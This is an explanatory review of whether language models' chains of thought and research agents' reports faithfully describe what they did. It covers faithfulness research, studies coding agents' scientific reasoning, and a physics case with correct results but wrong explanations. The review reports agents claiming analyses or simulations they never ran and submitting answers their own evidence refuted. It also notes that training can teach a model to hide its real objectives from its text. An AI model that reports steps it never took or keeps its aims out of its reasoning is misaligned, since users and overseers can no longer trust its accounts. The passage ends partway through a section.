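# Does a Language Model's Account of Its Own Scientific Analysis Describe What It Did?

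## What a model's account of its own analysis is, and how it can be wrong

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, the model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, adds the sides and answers 30 cm.

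Users used to prompt models for such text, but developers now train models to write it unprompted. A reasoning model is one that has learned, mostly through reward for correct answers, to write a long chain of thought before answering. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes this as a thinking phase whose length the caller can cap. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that users can no longer switch it off in flagship models.

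A research agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools to compute, simulate or experiment and read the results. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. Software around the model formats the prompt, passes the model's requests to its tools, adds the results to the conversation and repeats these steps until a stopping condition is met. They contrast such agents with DENDRAL, a 1965 program that inferred molecular structures from mass spectra using explicit rules, so that anyone could inspect every inference. An agent instead leaves a transcript containing the model's written reasoning, its tool calls, the tool outputs and a final report. Only the tool outputs come from outside the model, and even these may include text printed by code the model wrote.

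Suppose a biologist gives an agent 200 measurements of an enzyme's activity at different concentrations of the substance it acts on. She says she expects the activity to level off, and asks what the data show. The agent reports that it plotted the data, removed four outliers, tested two hypotheses (a straight line and a curve that levels off) and kept the curve. The report reads like any methods section, and she has to decide how much of it to believe.

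Researchers often treat a model's chain of thought as an account of its internal computation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% relied on this reading for a method or a safety argument. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did. The overall figure is an estimate because a language model classified the papers from excerpts.

### Why the text and the computation can differ

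To produce one token, a model passes the text so far through all its layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, and the token carries very little of the information in them. The token is then added to the text, which the model can use in later passes. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models reason in several steps, therefore treats the written steps as external memory, and notes that each extra token also gives the model another pass through its layers. But the written steps may be wrong, and later computation may not use them, as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out.

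Models can answer more accurately when they write out their reasoning first. Ariel and colleagues measured this gain over direct answers, and found that models told to give only the answer often reasoned in writing anyway. So they began the answer for the model and cut it short after a few words. The most accurate of their 36 models gained 16.0 points from chain of thought over these forced answers, but only 2.7 points over answers requested without forcing. The gain might come from the extra passes through the model rather than from the content of the sentences. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models, with suitable training, solved more problems after writing meaningless filler such as dots.

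Much of the work within a pass runs in parallel. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model given 24 ÷ 3 may recall the answer, place 24 in the eight times table and compute the division all at once, whereas a written explanation presents a single route step by step. They concede that most of the evidence for this parallel processing comes from smaller models.

Training is a second reason a model's account can be wrong. If reward depends only on the answer, an agent that picks the right curve earns the same reward whether or not its text describes how it picked. Barez and colleagues find no evidence that training for better performance makes explanations more faithful. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the general mistake of treating words that training has fitted to a process as a report on that process.

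None of this makes the text false. The model may need to write down the steps to solve a hard problem, in which case the text is part of the computation. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a piece of information from them, such as the answer the model will give. Steering means changing the activations during a run to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

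### Four questions about one report

"Is the agent's account true?" runs together several things that the biologist could want to know.

- **Did the reported steps happen?** The transcript should contain a call that draws a plot, a line of code that drops four rows, and two fits.
- **Did the written reasoning affect the conclusion?** The transcript alone can't settle this. Someone has to change the reasoning and see whether the agent still keeps the curve.
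- **Does the account name the factors that mattered?** Perhaps the biologist's remark about what she expected tipped the choice.
- **Does the conclusion follow from the evidence?** A statistician with the data file could judge this while knowing nothing about the model.

The answers are independent. Here are four ways the run might have gone, all ending with the same curve.

| What happened in the run | Steps happened? | Reasoning affected the conclusion? | Account names what mattered? | Conclusion follows? |
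|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent carried out every step, but the remark had already settled the answer. The account omits the remark. The data do favour the curve. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The agent never drew a plot. Prompted by the remark, which it omits, it wrote that the plot levels off, and that sentence led it to the curve. The measurements stop too early to show any levelling. | No | Yes | No | No |
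| The agent carried out every step, and its written comparison decided the matter. It says openly that it dropped four points because they lay far from the curve. With those points back in, the line fits just as well. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent never drew the plot it reports. It adds, correctly, that the remark had settled the answer before it wrote anything. The data do favour the curve. | No | No | Yes | Yes |

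For any two of the questions, at least one row has a yes for the first and a no for the second, and at least one has the reverse. A test that covers only one question can therefore miss a problem with another. A benchmark that scores only final answers would pass the agent that followed the biologist's hunch, because the hunch was right. A test of candour would pass the agent that threw out the awkward points, because it admitted doing so.

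Barez and colleagues give a similar list of what makes an explanation faithful. The steps must be relevant (negating one should change the answer), the conclusion must depend on them, the account must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning must be sound. They first say soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but then count it among the jointly necessary properties. It seems better to keep soundness separate, because an account can truthfully describe bad reasoning. Their list does not require that the steps took place. That question hardly arises in the triangle problem, where writing a step is carrying it out, but an agent can write "I plotted the data" without having made a plot.

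### Faithful, plausible, post-hoc

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) drew the distinction that most later work uses. Written reasoning is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it correctly reports what led the model to its answer. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse there than an obviously bad one. The biologist is in the same position if the remark led the model to its answer and the report leaves it out, because the account would then be unfaithful even if every sentence in it were true.

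Researchers can easily measure plausibility by asking readers, but faithfulness is harder to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have to assess it through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that the results can vary between tasks and models.

Two further terms concern what the text does rather than what it describes. Causal use means that the written steps affect the answer, so changing them changes it. Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning that the model writes after its computation has in effect settled the answer, and it justifies the answer without producing it, even if it appears above the answer on the page. Even causal use does not guarantee faithfulness. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) warns that when a chain of thought contributes to the answer, the model may also be using reasoning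 that it never writes down. The agent with the imaginary plot is an extreme case of causal use without faithfulness, because the sentence that affected its answer was false.

Researchers use "mirage" for two unrelated failures. In the missing-input sense, a mirage is a confident description and analysis of an image or data that the model never received. For example, the biologist's upload fails and the agent still describes 200 points levelling off. Experiments test for this by withholding an image. Researchers who use the pattern-imitation sense apply the word to step-by-step reasoning itself, claiming that it imitates training examples and fails outside them. On that view, the agent writes "plotted, removed outliers, tested two hypotheses" because analyses usually read that way, and it would fail on a dataset that called for something else. Experiments with controlled training data test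 that claim. A missing-input mirage is weak evidence about whether an agent reasons well when the file does arrive.

### Human precedents, and how far they carry over

People also misreport why they did things. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause, without consulting any memory of the process. On this account, people overlooked position because it seems a less plausible reason for liking stockings than knit or weave.

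Nisbett and Wilson's theory allows for correct reports, and an experiment they describe shows how. Subjects read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, then said how each detail had influenced their judgments of her. Outsiders who had never seen the file guessed how each detail would influence those judgments. For judgments of intelligence, the subjects' reports correlated .94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated .98. For how much they liked her, the subjects' reports correlated −.31. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

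They acknowledged that some of their subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies don't show that people could never report accurately. Others drew a much more favourable conclusion about verbal reports in general. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who in 1984 wanted such reports restored as "a rich source of data".

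The starkest cases come from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes a patient whose right hemisphere saw a snow scene while the left, which controls speech, saw a bird's foot. The patient's left hand pointed to a shovel, to go with the snow. When Gazzaniga asked why, the patient said the shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed. In another test, only the right hemisphere saw the command "stand up". The patient got up and, according to *A little history goes a long way*, explained that he had needed to stretch. Both answers were confabulations, made-up explanations that the speaker offers in good faith. The hemispheres are less separate than the classic account holds, though. *Visual integration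 across fixation* cites evidence that patients can report in words the presence and location of things on either side.

The biologist Peter Medawar (1964) made a related complaint about scientists in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* He answered yes, because papers misrepresent "the processes of thought" behind the work, but he made clear that he was not accusing anyone of misstating facts. Papers present observations first and let the conclusion emerge from them, when in fact the scientist started with an expectation that governed which observations to make. This may be the closest precedent for the enzyme report. The steps may all have happened and the conclusion may be sound, while the account of how the steps led to the conclusion follows a convention of scientific papers. A model that has learned to write from such papers has presumably learned the convention too.

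The outsider test carries over best to language models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. When the models were shown the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated +0.24 with what they did. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well, at +0.28. The study tested forecasts of behaviour, not explanations of a finished analysis, and Blandfort and Pawar also cite work from the AI company Anthropic that found some introspection on activations, stronger in more capable models. Still, the results fit what Nisbett and Wilson would have expected, which is fluent self-description that draws on general knowledge.

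These human cases differ from a language model's in mechanism and timing. The split-brain patient confabulated because the speaking half of his brain lacked the information. In a language model, the same network produces both the answer and the explanation, so an unfaithful account must have a different cause. The shoppers explained a choice they had already made, so their explanation couldn't change it. An agent's final report also comes after the analysis, but its chain of thought comes earlier and feeds into what follows. The human studies are therefore a better guide to the report than to the chain of thought.

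Barez and colleagues argue that people's tendency to rationalise does not excuse models that do the same. They note that in critical matters people's accounts are cross-examined against documents and other evidence, while a chain of thought often is not, and that training can, even by accident, teach a model to keep its real objectives out of its text. They add that researchers may inspect a model's activations in a way nobody may inspect a person's thoughts. A model's analysis is also easy to repeat, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could not make a shopper forget the stockings and choose again from a rearranged table. The biologist can delete her remark from the request, run the agent on the same file fifty more times, and count how often it still keeps the curve.

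## Large-scale coding of research agents' transcripts

Reading an agent's transcript takes less work than rerunning the agent fifty times, and in April 2026 Ríos-García and colleagues published an attempt to read transcripts systematically. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks and coded a sample of the transcripts for how the agents handled hypotheses and evidence. They concluded that agents carry out scientific workflows without reasoning scientifically. The transcripts do contain some plainly bad reasoning, but the best-known figure, that agents ignored evidence in 68% of transcripts, depends on a definition of ignoring evidence that would also include a good deal of competent work.

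### The tasks and the agents

The team built Corral, a framework in which a server gives the agent a task description and a set of tools, then scores the answer it submits. The tasks come from eight domains. Four are routine, meaning that the agent has to follow a well-defined route to the answer: running molecular simulations, building model surfaces for catalysis studies, training a program to predict material properties, and operating a real atomic force microscope. In three others, the agent has to work out something hidden: which metal ions are in a simulated solution, by adding reagents; the identity of a molecule, from its spectra (the problem DENDRAL was built to solve); or the wiring of a resistor network, from measurements between its nodes. The eighth domain, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls between these two groups.

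The agents ran on GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Each model was tested in two agent designs. In ReAct, the model writes its thoughts and tool requests in a single stream of text. In structured tool calling, it sends requests in a fixed format, and nothing prompts it to explain them.

Scores mostly fell as the tasks became less routine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the ReAct design solved every surface-building task but only 28% of the ion problems with the most candidate ions. The microscope was an exception among the routine domains, since every ReAct agent scored zero at its two least guided levels. The model mattered far more to success than the agent design did. In a statistical analysis, the model's reasoning ability, estimated from separate quiz questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the agent design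 accounted for 1.5%.

GPT-OSS-120B is a large exception to that average. It built every surface correctly with structured tool calling and none with ReAct. Malformed responses affected 41% of its transcripts, which may be part of the reason. The team coded only ReAct transcripts, so GPT-OSS-120B's share of the sample comes from a design in which it barely worked.

### Turning a transcript into a graph

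Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded 626 transcripts, about 2.5% of the runs, in two passes. The team chose ReAct transcripts because they contain explicit reasoning.

In the first pass, Claude labelled the steps. A hypothesis is a claim the agent could revise, and a test is any action that seeks information. Evidence is what a tool returns. A judgment interprets evidence rather than just repeating it. A commitment is an answer the agent settles on and won't revise, even though the evidence does not yet fully support it. Claude had to back each label with a quotation and was instructed not to infer hidden thoughts.

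The second pass joined the steps with arrows. A hypothesis can lead to a test, a test yields evidence, evidence informs a judgment, and a judgment can contradict a hypothesis. An arrow from one hypothesis to the revised version that replaces it marks an update. Software then searched each graph for patterns of good practice and breakdown that the team had defined in advance.

Here is part of one run by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent had to identify a molecule from several spectra, including a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms sit in each kind of position.

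| What the transcript contains | Label | Place in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The compound is a particular isopropyl ester | Hypothesis | |
| A tool call that simulates the ester's spectrum | Test | Yields the evidence below |
| The simulation shows six hydrogens at a position where the real spectrum shows three | Evidence | Informs the judgment below |
| "So this isn't isopropyl ester" | Judgment | Contradicts the hypothesis |
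| The agent remarks that simulations are approximate, and submits the ester | Commitment | No arrow to a revised hypothesis |

The agent ruled out the ester and then submitted it, which the software recorded as a "contradiction without repair".

### The rates

Five patterns carry most of the argument. The percentages are shares of transcripts in which the pattern turned up.

| Pattern | What the graph shows | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
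|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ignored | A tool output that informs nothing later | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No belief update | No hypothesis gives way to a revised one | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Untested claim | A hypothesis with no arrow to a test | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revision after refutation | Evidence leads the agent to a new hypothesis | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Convergent tests | Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

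Most of these percentages are easy to misread. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* correctly reports that the agent ignored evidence at least once in 68% of transcripts. Suppose an agent reads ten tool outputs per transcript and has a one-in-nine chance of failing to mention each one. About 69% of its transcripts will contain an ignored output, although it mentions eight-ninths of what it reads on average. An agent that gathers more evidence also has more chances to ignore some, which raises its rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to make the most tool calls of the three models, and it has the highest rate.

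The 71% includes runs in which the first hypothesis was right and routine tasks that barely needed one. The 26% is also a share of all transcripts, including those in which nothing was refuted. Science News reports it as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence, which would be a much worse result. It is fairer to compare how often agents revised a hypothesis after refutation with how often they left a contradiction unrepaired. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the first in 41% of its transcripts and the second in 23%. One transcript can contain both, so these figures don't yield a success rate, but they do show that the agent sometimes revised its hypotheses. For GPT-4o the two rates were about equal, at 21% and 24%.

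### Does "ignored" mean ignored?

Agents ignored evidence in 82% of transcripts on routine tasks, 66% on synthesis planning and 60% on tasks with something hidden. One would expect roughly the reverse, because the routine domains include the ones where agents scored best.

Much of the 82% probably comes from how the coding rules treat routine work. Claude had to label every tool output as evidence, even a message confirming that a file had been saved. It could record that evidence informed a hypothesis, a judgment or a commitment, but not that it informed the next test. If an agent retrieves a crystal structure and passes it to the simulation tool without comment, the structure counts as ignored, even though the simulation could not have run without it. Routine work consists largely of such hand-offs.

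Even the example that Ríos-García and colleagues chose to illustrate ignored evidence is debatable. A tool gave the agent 20 candidate molecules, including the right one, and the agent then tried structures one at a time. According to the caption, it never consulted the list. But the agent wrote about the list, "let me focus on those with methyl ester groups", and the next structure it simulated was a methyl ester, so it used the list badly rather than ignoring it.

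The software may also have caused some of the forgetting. When a run grew too long for the model's input, Corral cut earlier tool outputs to 100 characters, so the agent could no longer refer back to the full text of a spectrum, for example.

Three experts reviewed the coding of 25 transcripts. They agreed with Claude on 95.7% of items and with one another on 92.6%. The validation is weaker than these rates suggest, because the experts seem to have judged only the labels and arrows that Claude had already assigned. That would catch a wrong arrow but do little to catch a missing one, and evidence counts as ignored when an arrow is missing. Claude was also instructed to leave out any arrow it was unsure of.

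High agreement was also easy to reach because the experts marked almost all of the coding correct. They hardly ever agreed on which parts were wrong. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.067 between the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team prefers an adjusted version that gives 0.853, but with two categories that version is just the raw agreement rescaled (2 × 0.926 − 1 ≈ 0.85).

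Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded its own transcripts along with those of two other models, which could have biased the results in its favor. The figures for evidence show little sign of this, since its own transcripts received the worst rate of the three. A contradiction in the study's appendix is a bigger problem. One passage puts the rate of revision after refutation at 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but the table of results by model gives 41% and 21%. The table is consistent with the headline numbers, and the passage may be left over from an earlier round of coding.

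A part of the study that gets less attention supports the team's conclusion better. Human experts annotated 773 transcripts by hand, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o agents in both agent designs. They recorded 1,465 cases, nearly two per transcript, of an agent repeating tool calls without taking in new information, and 973 cases of wrong reasoning. The experts identified these failures directly in the transcripts instead of inferring them from a missing arrow. Only one expert annotated each transcript, so their consistency can't be checked. The annotations are more favorable to the agents on validation, with 1,433 attempts to validate a result and 276 places where a needed validation was missing.

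All of this coding relies on written text. An agent may use a result without mentioning it, or cite a result in support of a conclusion it had already reached. No improvement in the labelling would fix this. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives a short proof. For any transcript, one can construct two agents that would both produce it word for word, only one of which would change its answer if the data changed. A scorer who sees only that transcript has to give both agents the same mark.

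So the coding can't establish that a particular process produced an answer, or rule it out. It is better suited to the last of the four questions about the enzyme report, whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. In the ester run it doesn't, whatever happened inside the network. The same is true of some runs in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, where agents working with a simulated particle detector used incorrect reasoning to reach results that looked correct.

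### Inserting parts of earlier runs

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether a better start would help. They took tasks that an agent solved between 20% and 80% of the time and stored transcripts of its successes and failures. They then started new runs with part of an earlier run in the agent's history, either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. The software reran the old tool calls so that the results were current, and the agent had no indication that the steps were not its own. Each condition had 15 trials per task.

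On property prediction, a routine task, inheriting one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise the agent's success rate above its ordinary level. Steps from failed runs did limited harm, and success stayed at 40% or higher. On spectra and ion identification, however, early steps from a successful run brought little or no benefit, and success jumped only when the agent inherited nearly the whole run. Inheriting nearly all of a failed run lowered success to 12% or less.

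The team takes this as evidence that the weakness lies in the models, since even the reasoning from a successful run helps so little until the end. A more ordinary explanation is that the early steps of an identification task mostly collect data that any agent would collect, and the interpretation comes later. One or two steps before the end, the history may already contain the answer, and an agent given that history may only have to copy the answer, whether or not it is right.

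On either reading, the contents of a transcript can strongly affect the conclusion an agent later reaches, which is relevant to whether written reasoning influences that conclusion. But the inserted steps contained thoughts, tool calls and results together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the agent's words from the effect of the data. It also measured success rates rather than reasoning patterns, so it doesn't directly support the claim in the study's abstract that these patterns persist when agents are given nearly complete successful runs.

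The study's reliability figures need similar care. On spectra and ion identification, the chance that repeated runs would all succeed fell below 5% within four to six runs. An agent that succeeds half the time could produce a figure this low, because the chance that five independent runs all succeed would be about 3%.

### No human baseline

According to the study, agents do not adapt their reasoning to the task "as a human practitioner would". However, the team coded no human practitioners, and nobody else appears to have applied the scheme to people. *Transect* (2026) cites *How scientists really reason*, a study of real-world laboratories, but neither that study nor other research on how scientists reason at work gives rates for these patterns.

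The 68% figure is hard to interpret without a human baseline. Under these rules, a chemist who reads a pH and moves on to the next reagent without comment would have ignored evidence, as would anyone whose notebook records a measurement without remarking on it. The human rate is very unlikely to be near zero, and it could conceivably be higher than the agents', because ReAct prompts models to write out thoughts that people would keep to themselves.

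The nearest comparison is between the hypotheses that models and humans propose. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the researchers who wrote 121,640 preprints to rate hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in those preprints, and 6,749 took part. Every model proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, far less often than the humans did. That would fit with a reluctance to look for refutation, but it doesn't show how either group treats evidence once they have it.

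### Recording each change of belief

The models in the Corral study are several generations old as of late 2026. Science News notes that agents built on reasoning models have not yet been tested on the benchmark, although GPT-OSS-120B does generate reasoning tokens. No one seems to have fully repeated the coding on a 2026 model.

The closest thing to one is a comparison group in a July 2026 study by Takahara and Mizoguchi, *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. They gave an agent built on GPT-5.5 tools for materials science and asked it to find out which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces favors for a family of compounds, and why. They sorted the steps from three runs of an ordinary planning agent into categories similar to those used for Corral. Tests made up 83% of the steps and belief updates 0%.

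The comparison between the two agents is uneven, so this result is weaker confirmation on a newer model than it appears. The other agent in the study had a tool for stating and changing its beliefs, and each use that changed a belief counted as an update. The planning agent had no such tool, and nobody had asked it to state beliefs. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that prompting might have led it to state some.

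The tool is part of the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. An agent registers each hypothesis with the probability that it is true and a written reason. To change the probability, the agent has to attach a piece of evidence, state which way it points and, if it comes from a computation or analysis, certify that the result is trustworthy. The agent can't mark a hypothesis as supported if its probability is below 0.8, or as refuted if its probability is above 0.2. The software records every entry in an append-only log.

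A reader can therefore follow an idea through a run. In one run, the agent proposed that a textbook electronic effect explained the arrangement of atoms in certain oxides. The idea started at 0.50 and had fallen to 0.14 when the agent refuted it. A refined version fell from 0.58 to 0.18, and the agent then looked for a different explanation. In a normal transcript, someone would have to piece this history together from scattered remarks.

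The log also makes one kind of neglect easy to see without a labeller or any judgment about missing arrows. In one of three runs with GPT-4.1, an older model, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

The log can't show whether the stated probabilities influenced the agent's choice of conclusion. The agent itself supplies the probabilities, picks the evidence and certifies it. In the study's three main runs, every hypothesis that the agent initially rated above 0.7 ended up as supported. The agent may have given high ratings only to good hypotheses, or it may have judged its favourites too leniently. Takahara and Mizoguchi mention both possibilities and suggest an independent auditor as a next step. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (November 2026) presents a method that likewise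 records which hypotheses an agent overturned and which questions it left open, but the paper still advises expert validation before high-stakes use.

### Can newer models update beliefs correctly?

An agent that never writes down a change of belief might be unable to revise its beliefs properly, or might just not have been asked. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this ability directly, using Bayes' rule as the standard. The rule makes the new probability of a hypothesis proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the observed result if the hypothesis were true.

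Their main test, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins so that models can't answer from memory. The prompt specifies how each protein's properties vary and how each experiment measures them. One small example has four equally likely proteins and an experiment that returns a value of −1.47. Two of the proteins almost never produce such a value. For the other two, Xylocorein and Nebulase, the probability densities at that value are about 0.354 and 0.012. The correct probability for Xylocorein is therefore 0.354 ÷ (0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, answered 0.643 with its reasoning mode off and 0.967 with it on.

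The wider results follow the same pattern. With reasoning off, all five models tested drifted far from the correct probabilities within a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner choosing its own experiments did. With reasoning on, the newer models gave nearly exact probabilities on the simple version of ProteinWorld, and their written working looks like part of the calculation. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut short when the model ran out of space.

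A harder version has no exact formula and calls for simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but couldn't run code. It described drawing random samples and averaging them, then reported probabilities as if it had done so, giving 0.847 for a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. (This description comes from Google's summary of the model's reasoning, as the full version is not public.) When given a Python tool, it wrote a sound simulation and answered 0.266. Gemma 4 31B, also tested without a way to run code, noticed that it couldn't run a simulation and approximated by hand.

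The invented simulation is a worse sign than an unmentioned tool output. The method was appropriate and the description plausible, but the transcript contains no tool call for the simulation, which shows that it was never run.

These results make it less likely that agents fail to revise beliefs because they are unable to, but they don't establish what agents do in research. Filbry and colleagues gave the models every relevant distribution and asked for probabilities, whereas the biologist's agent has to identify without prompting that a result bears on its hypothesis and decide how much weight to give it.

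Newer models seem better at that kind of judgment but still unreliable. *DISCERN* (2026) scores agents from 0 to 100 on several aspects of scientific work. GPT-6 Astra gets 79 for recognising issues and 72 for the calibration of its results, compared with 31 and 30 for the older GPT-4.1. In *NIBench* (2026), agents decide whether neuroimaging evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. Having the data raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 40.7% to 73.1% across three questions, so it was clearly using the data.

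Claude Opus 5.5 also reached 73.1% with the data. It made 18 judgments that were too certain and 11 that were too cautious. In all three of its runs, it called one claim supported although the association held up in only 68% of 2,000 repetitions of the analysis with resampled participants, which the benchmark treats as undetermined. *NIBench* traces such errors to how the agents weighed the evidence after they had obtained reproducible numbers, so the errors could occur even when every tool call in the transcript was correct.

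## Checking an agent's explanation against its own data and logs

When a model explains how it found the perimeter of a triangle, a reader has only the explanation. A research agent also leaves tool calls and their outputs, which the software around the model records whether or not the agent mentions them. The biologist can check this log for the steps that the enzyme agent reports. If the agent also says that activity levels off because the enzyme is saturated, the log can't confirm that, but the biologist can check what this explanation implies against the measurements.

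An agent may claim a step it never took, or it may take every step it claims and then explain a real result wrongly. A reviewer can find invented steps fairly directly by checking the logs. Finding a wrong explanation takes more work, because the reviewer has to work out what the explanation predicts and check that against the data.

### Muons and electrons in ice

Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, checked agents' explanations against their data and logs for a problem in particle physics. The agents had a simulation of a single light sensor in glacial ice, like those in neutrino detectors, and had to find out whether the arrival times of light at the sensor can distinguish muons from electrons. Both particles produce Cherenkov light, which a charged particle gives off when it travels through a material faster than light does. The light leaves in a cone at a fixed angle to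 the particle's path.

At the simulated energy, a muon travels in a straight line for 100 metres or more. Most of its light misses the sensor, but the cone of light from one short stretch of the track hits it, and those photons arrive within a few nanoseconds of each other. A small number of photons arrive later, either because they scattered in the ice or because they came from electrons that the muon knocked loose. An electron, by contrast, sets off a shower of secondary particles within a few metres, and the light from the shower reaches the sensor over about 10 nanoseconds.

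This suggests that a good way to tell the two particles apart is to compare the fraction of each one's photons that arrive within 1 nanosecond of the first. Muons have the higher fraction. The standard deviation of the arrival times doesn't separate them at every distance. It is about 2 to 4 nanoseconds larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres from the track, but at 10 metres it is about the same for both, because a sharp burst with a few late photons happens to have about the same standard deviation as a broad shower.

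Eulig ran 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6, five for each of four prompts, plus one episode per prompt with Gemini 2.5 Flash and one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two columns of the table below count the episodes in which the agent reached a result that looked right but explained it wrongly.

| Prompt | What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The question and the simulator | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
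| Procedure | The question and five mandatory steps, including one to challenge its own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Formula | The 1-nanosecond measure and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Hint | Both measures, with one partly correct claim and one false claim about them | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

An episode counted only if the agent's result held but its explanation failed. The result held if rerunning the agent's method on its own data, at the distances it offered as evidence, reproduced what it claimed. The explanation failed if the simulated events contradicted it, or if the agent stated it as a general rule after testing it at only one or two distances. An episode could not count if the agent picked a measure without explaining why it worked.

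The totals are therefore 4 of 20 and 3 of 8. (The conference abstract of *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* gives 4 of 8. The extra case is probably a Gemini 2.5 Pro episode that the full paper treats as a plain failure, because the agent claimed near-complete separation at 10 metres and its own run showed almost none.) These rates are low partly because many agents had little opportunity to give a wrong explanation. Seven of the 28 episodes contained no explanation for the final choice, and in another seven the prompt had supplied the formula and the physics. The explanation was wrong in 8 of the remaining 14.

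The zero for Claude under the procedure prompt is less encouraging than it looks. Four of those five agents gave up on timing, used the number of photons or a statistical classifier instead, and gave no explanation. They had computed the fraction of early photons, but with windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, which blur the muon's sharp burst. Two of the five agents correctly described the late light from electrons knocked loose, which implies using a narrow early window, but neither agent used one. So correct physics in a transcript may have had no influence on what the agent did next.

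### Two meanings of early

Three of the Claude agents with the open prompt correctly identified that early light matters. But they defined "early" relative to each event, as the first 20 to 25% of the time between its first and last photons, and computed the fraction of photons that arrived in that window. Eulig computed the fraction for the same simulated events using a fixed window of 1 nanosecond.

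| Measure | Distance | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction in the first 20–25% of the event | 10 m | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Fraction in the first 20–25% of the event | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fraction in the first nanosecond | 10 m | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Fraction in the first nanosecond | 17 m | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The agents saw values of 0.92 and 0.69 and reasoned that an electron's compact shower delivers its light in a sharper initial burst. The fixed window reverses the order, and muons have the sharper burst by a factor of about two.

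The relative window misled them because electrons and muons produce different numbers of photons close to the track, where the median electron event had 114 photons and the median muon event had 14. With 114 photons, there is a good chance that at least one scattered a long way and arrived very late, which makes the event last longer. If the last photon arrives after 200 nanoseconds in an electron event and after 20 in a muon event, a quarter of the event is 50 nanoseconds for the electron and only 5 for the muon. Fifty nanoseconds is long enough to include nearly the entire shower. At 25 metres both particles yield around four photons, and the difference disappears.

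All three agents noticed that the separation faded with distance, and they openly limited their claims to the range where the measure worked. But their explanations of why it worked there were wrong.

Calling this a contradiction with the agents' own data is a little harsh, because nothing they had calculated at 10 metres conflicted with their explanation. The conflict appears only when someone uses the saved photon times to compute a quantity that none of the three agents computed. One agent wrote simply that "electrons have a higher early fraction than muons", which is true of the fraction it had measured. Eulig reads such sentences as claims about the underlying physics, since that is what a particle physicist would want from them, but a more lenient coder might have let this one pass. The three agents also put other measures, such as the total number of photons, first in their reports.

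### An agent that corrected the prompt and then misread its own table

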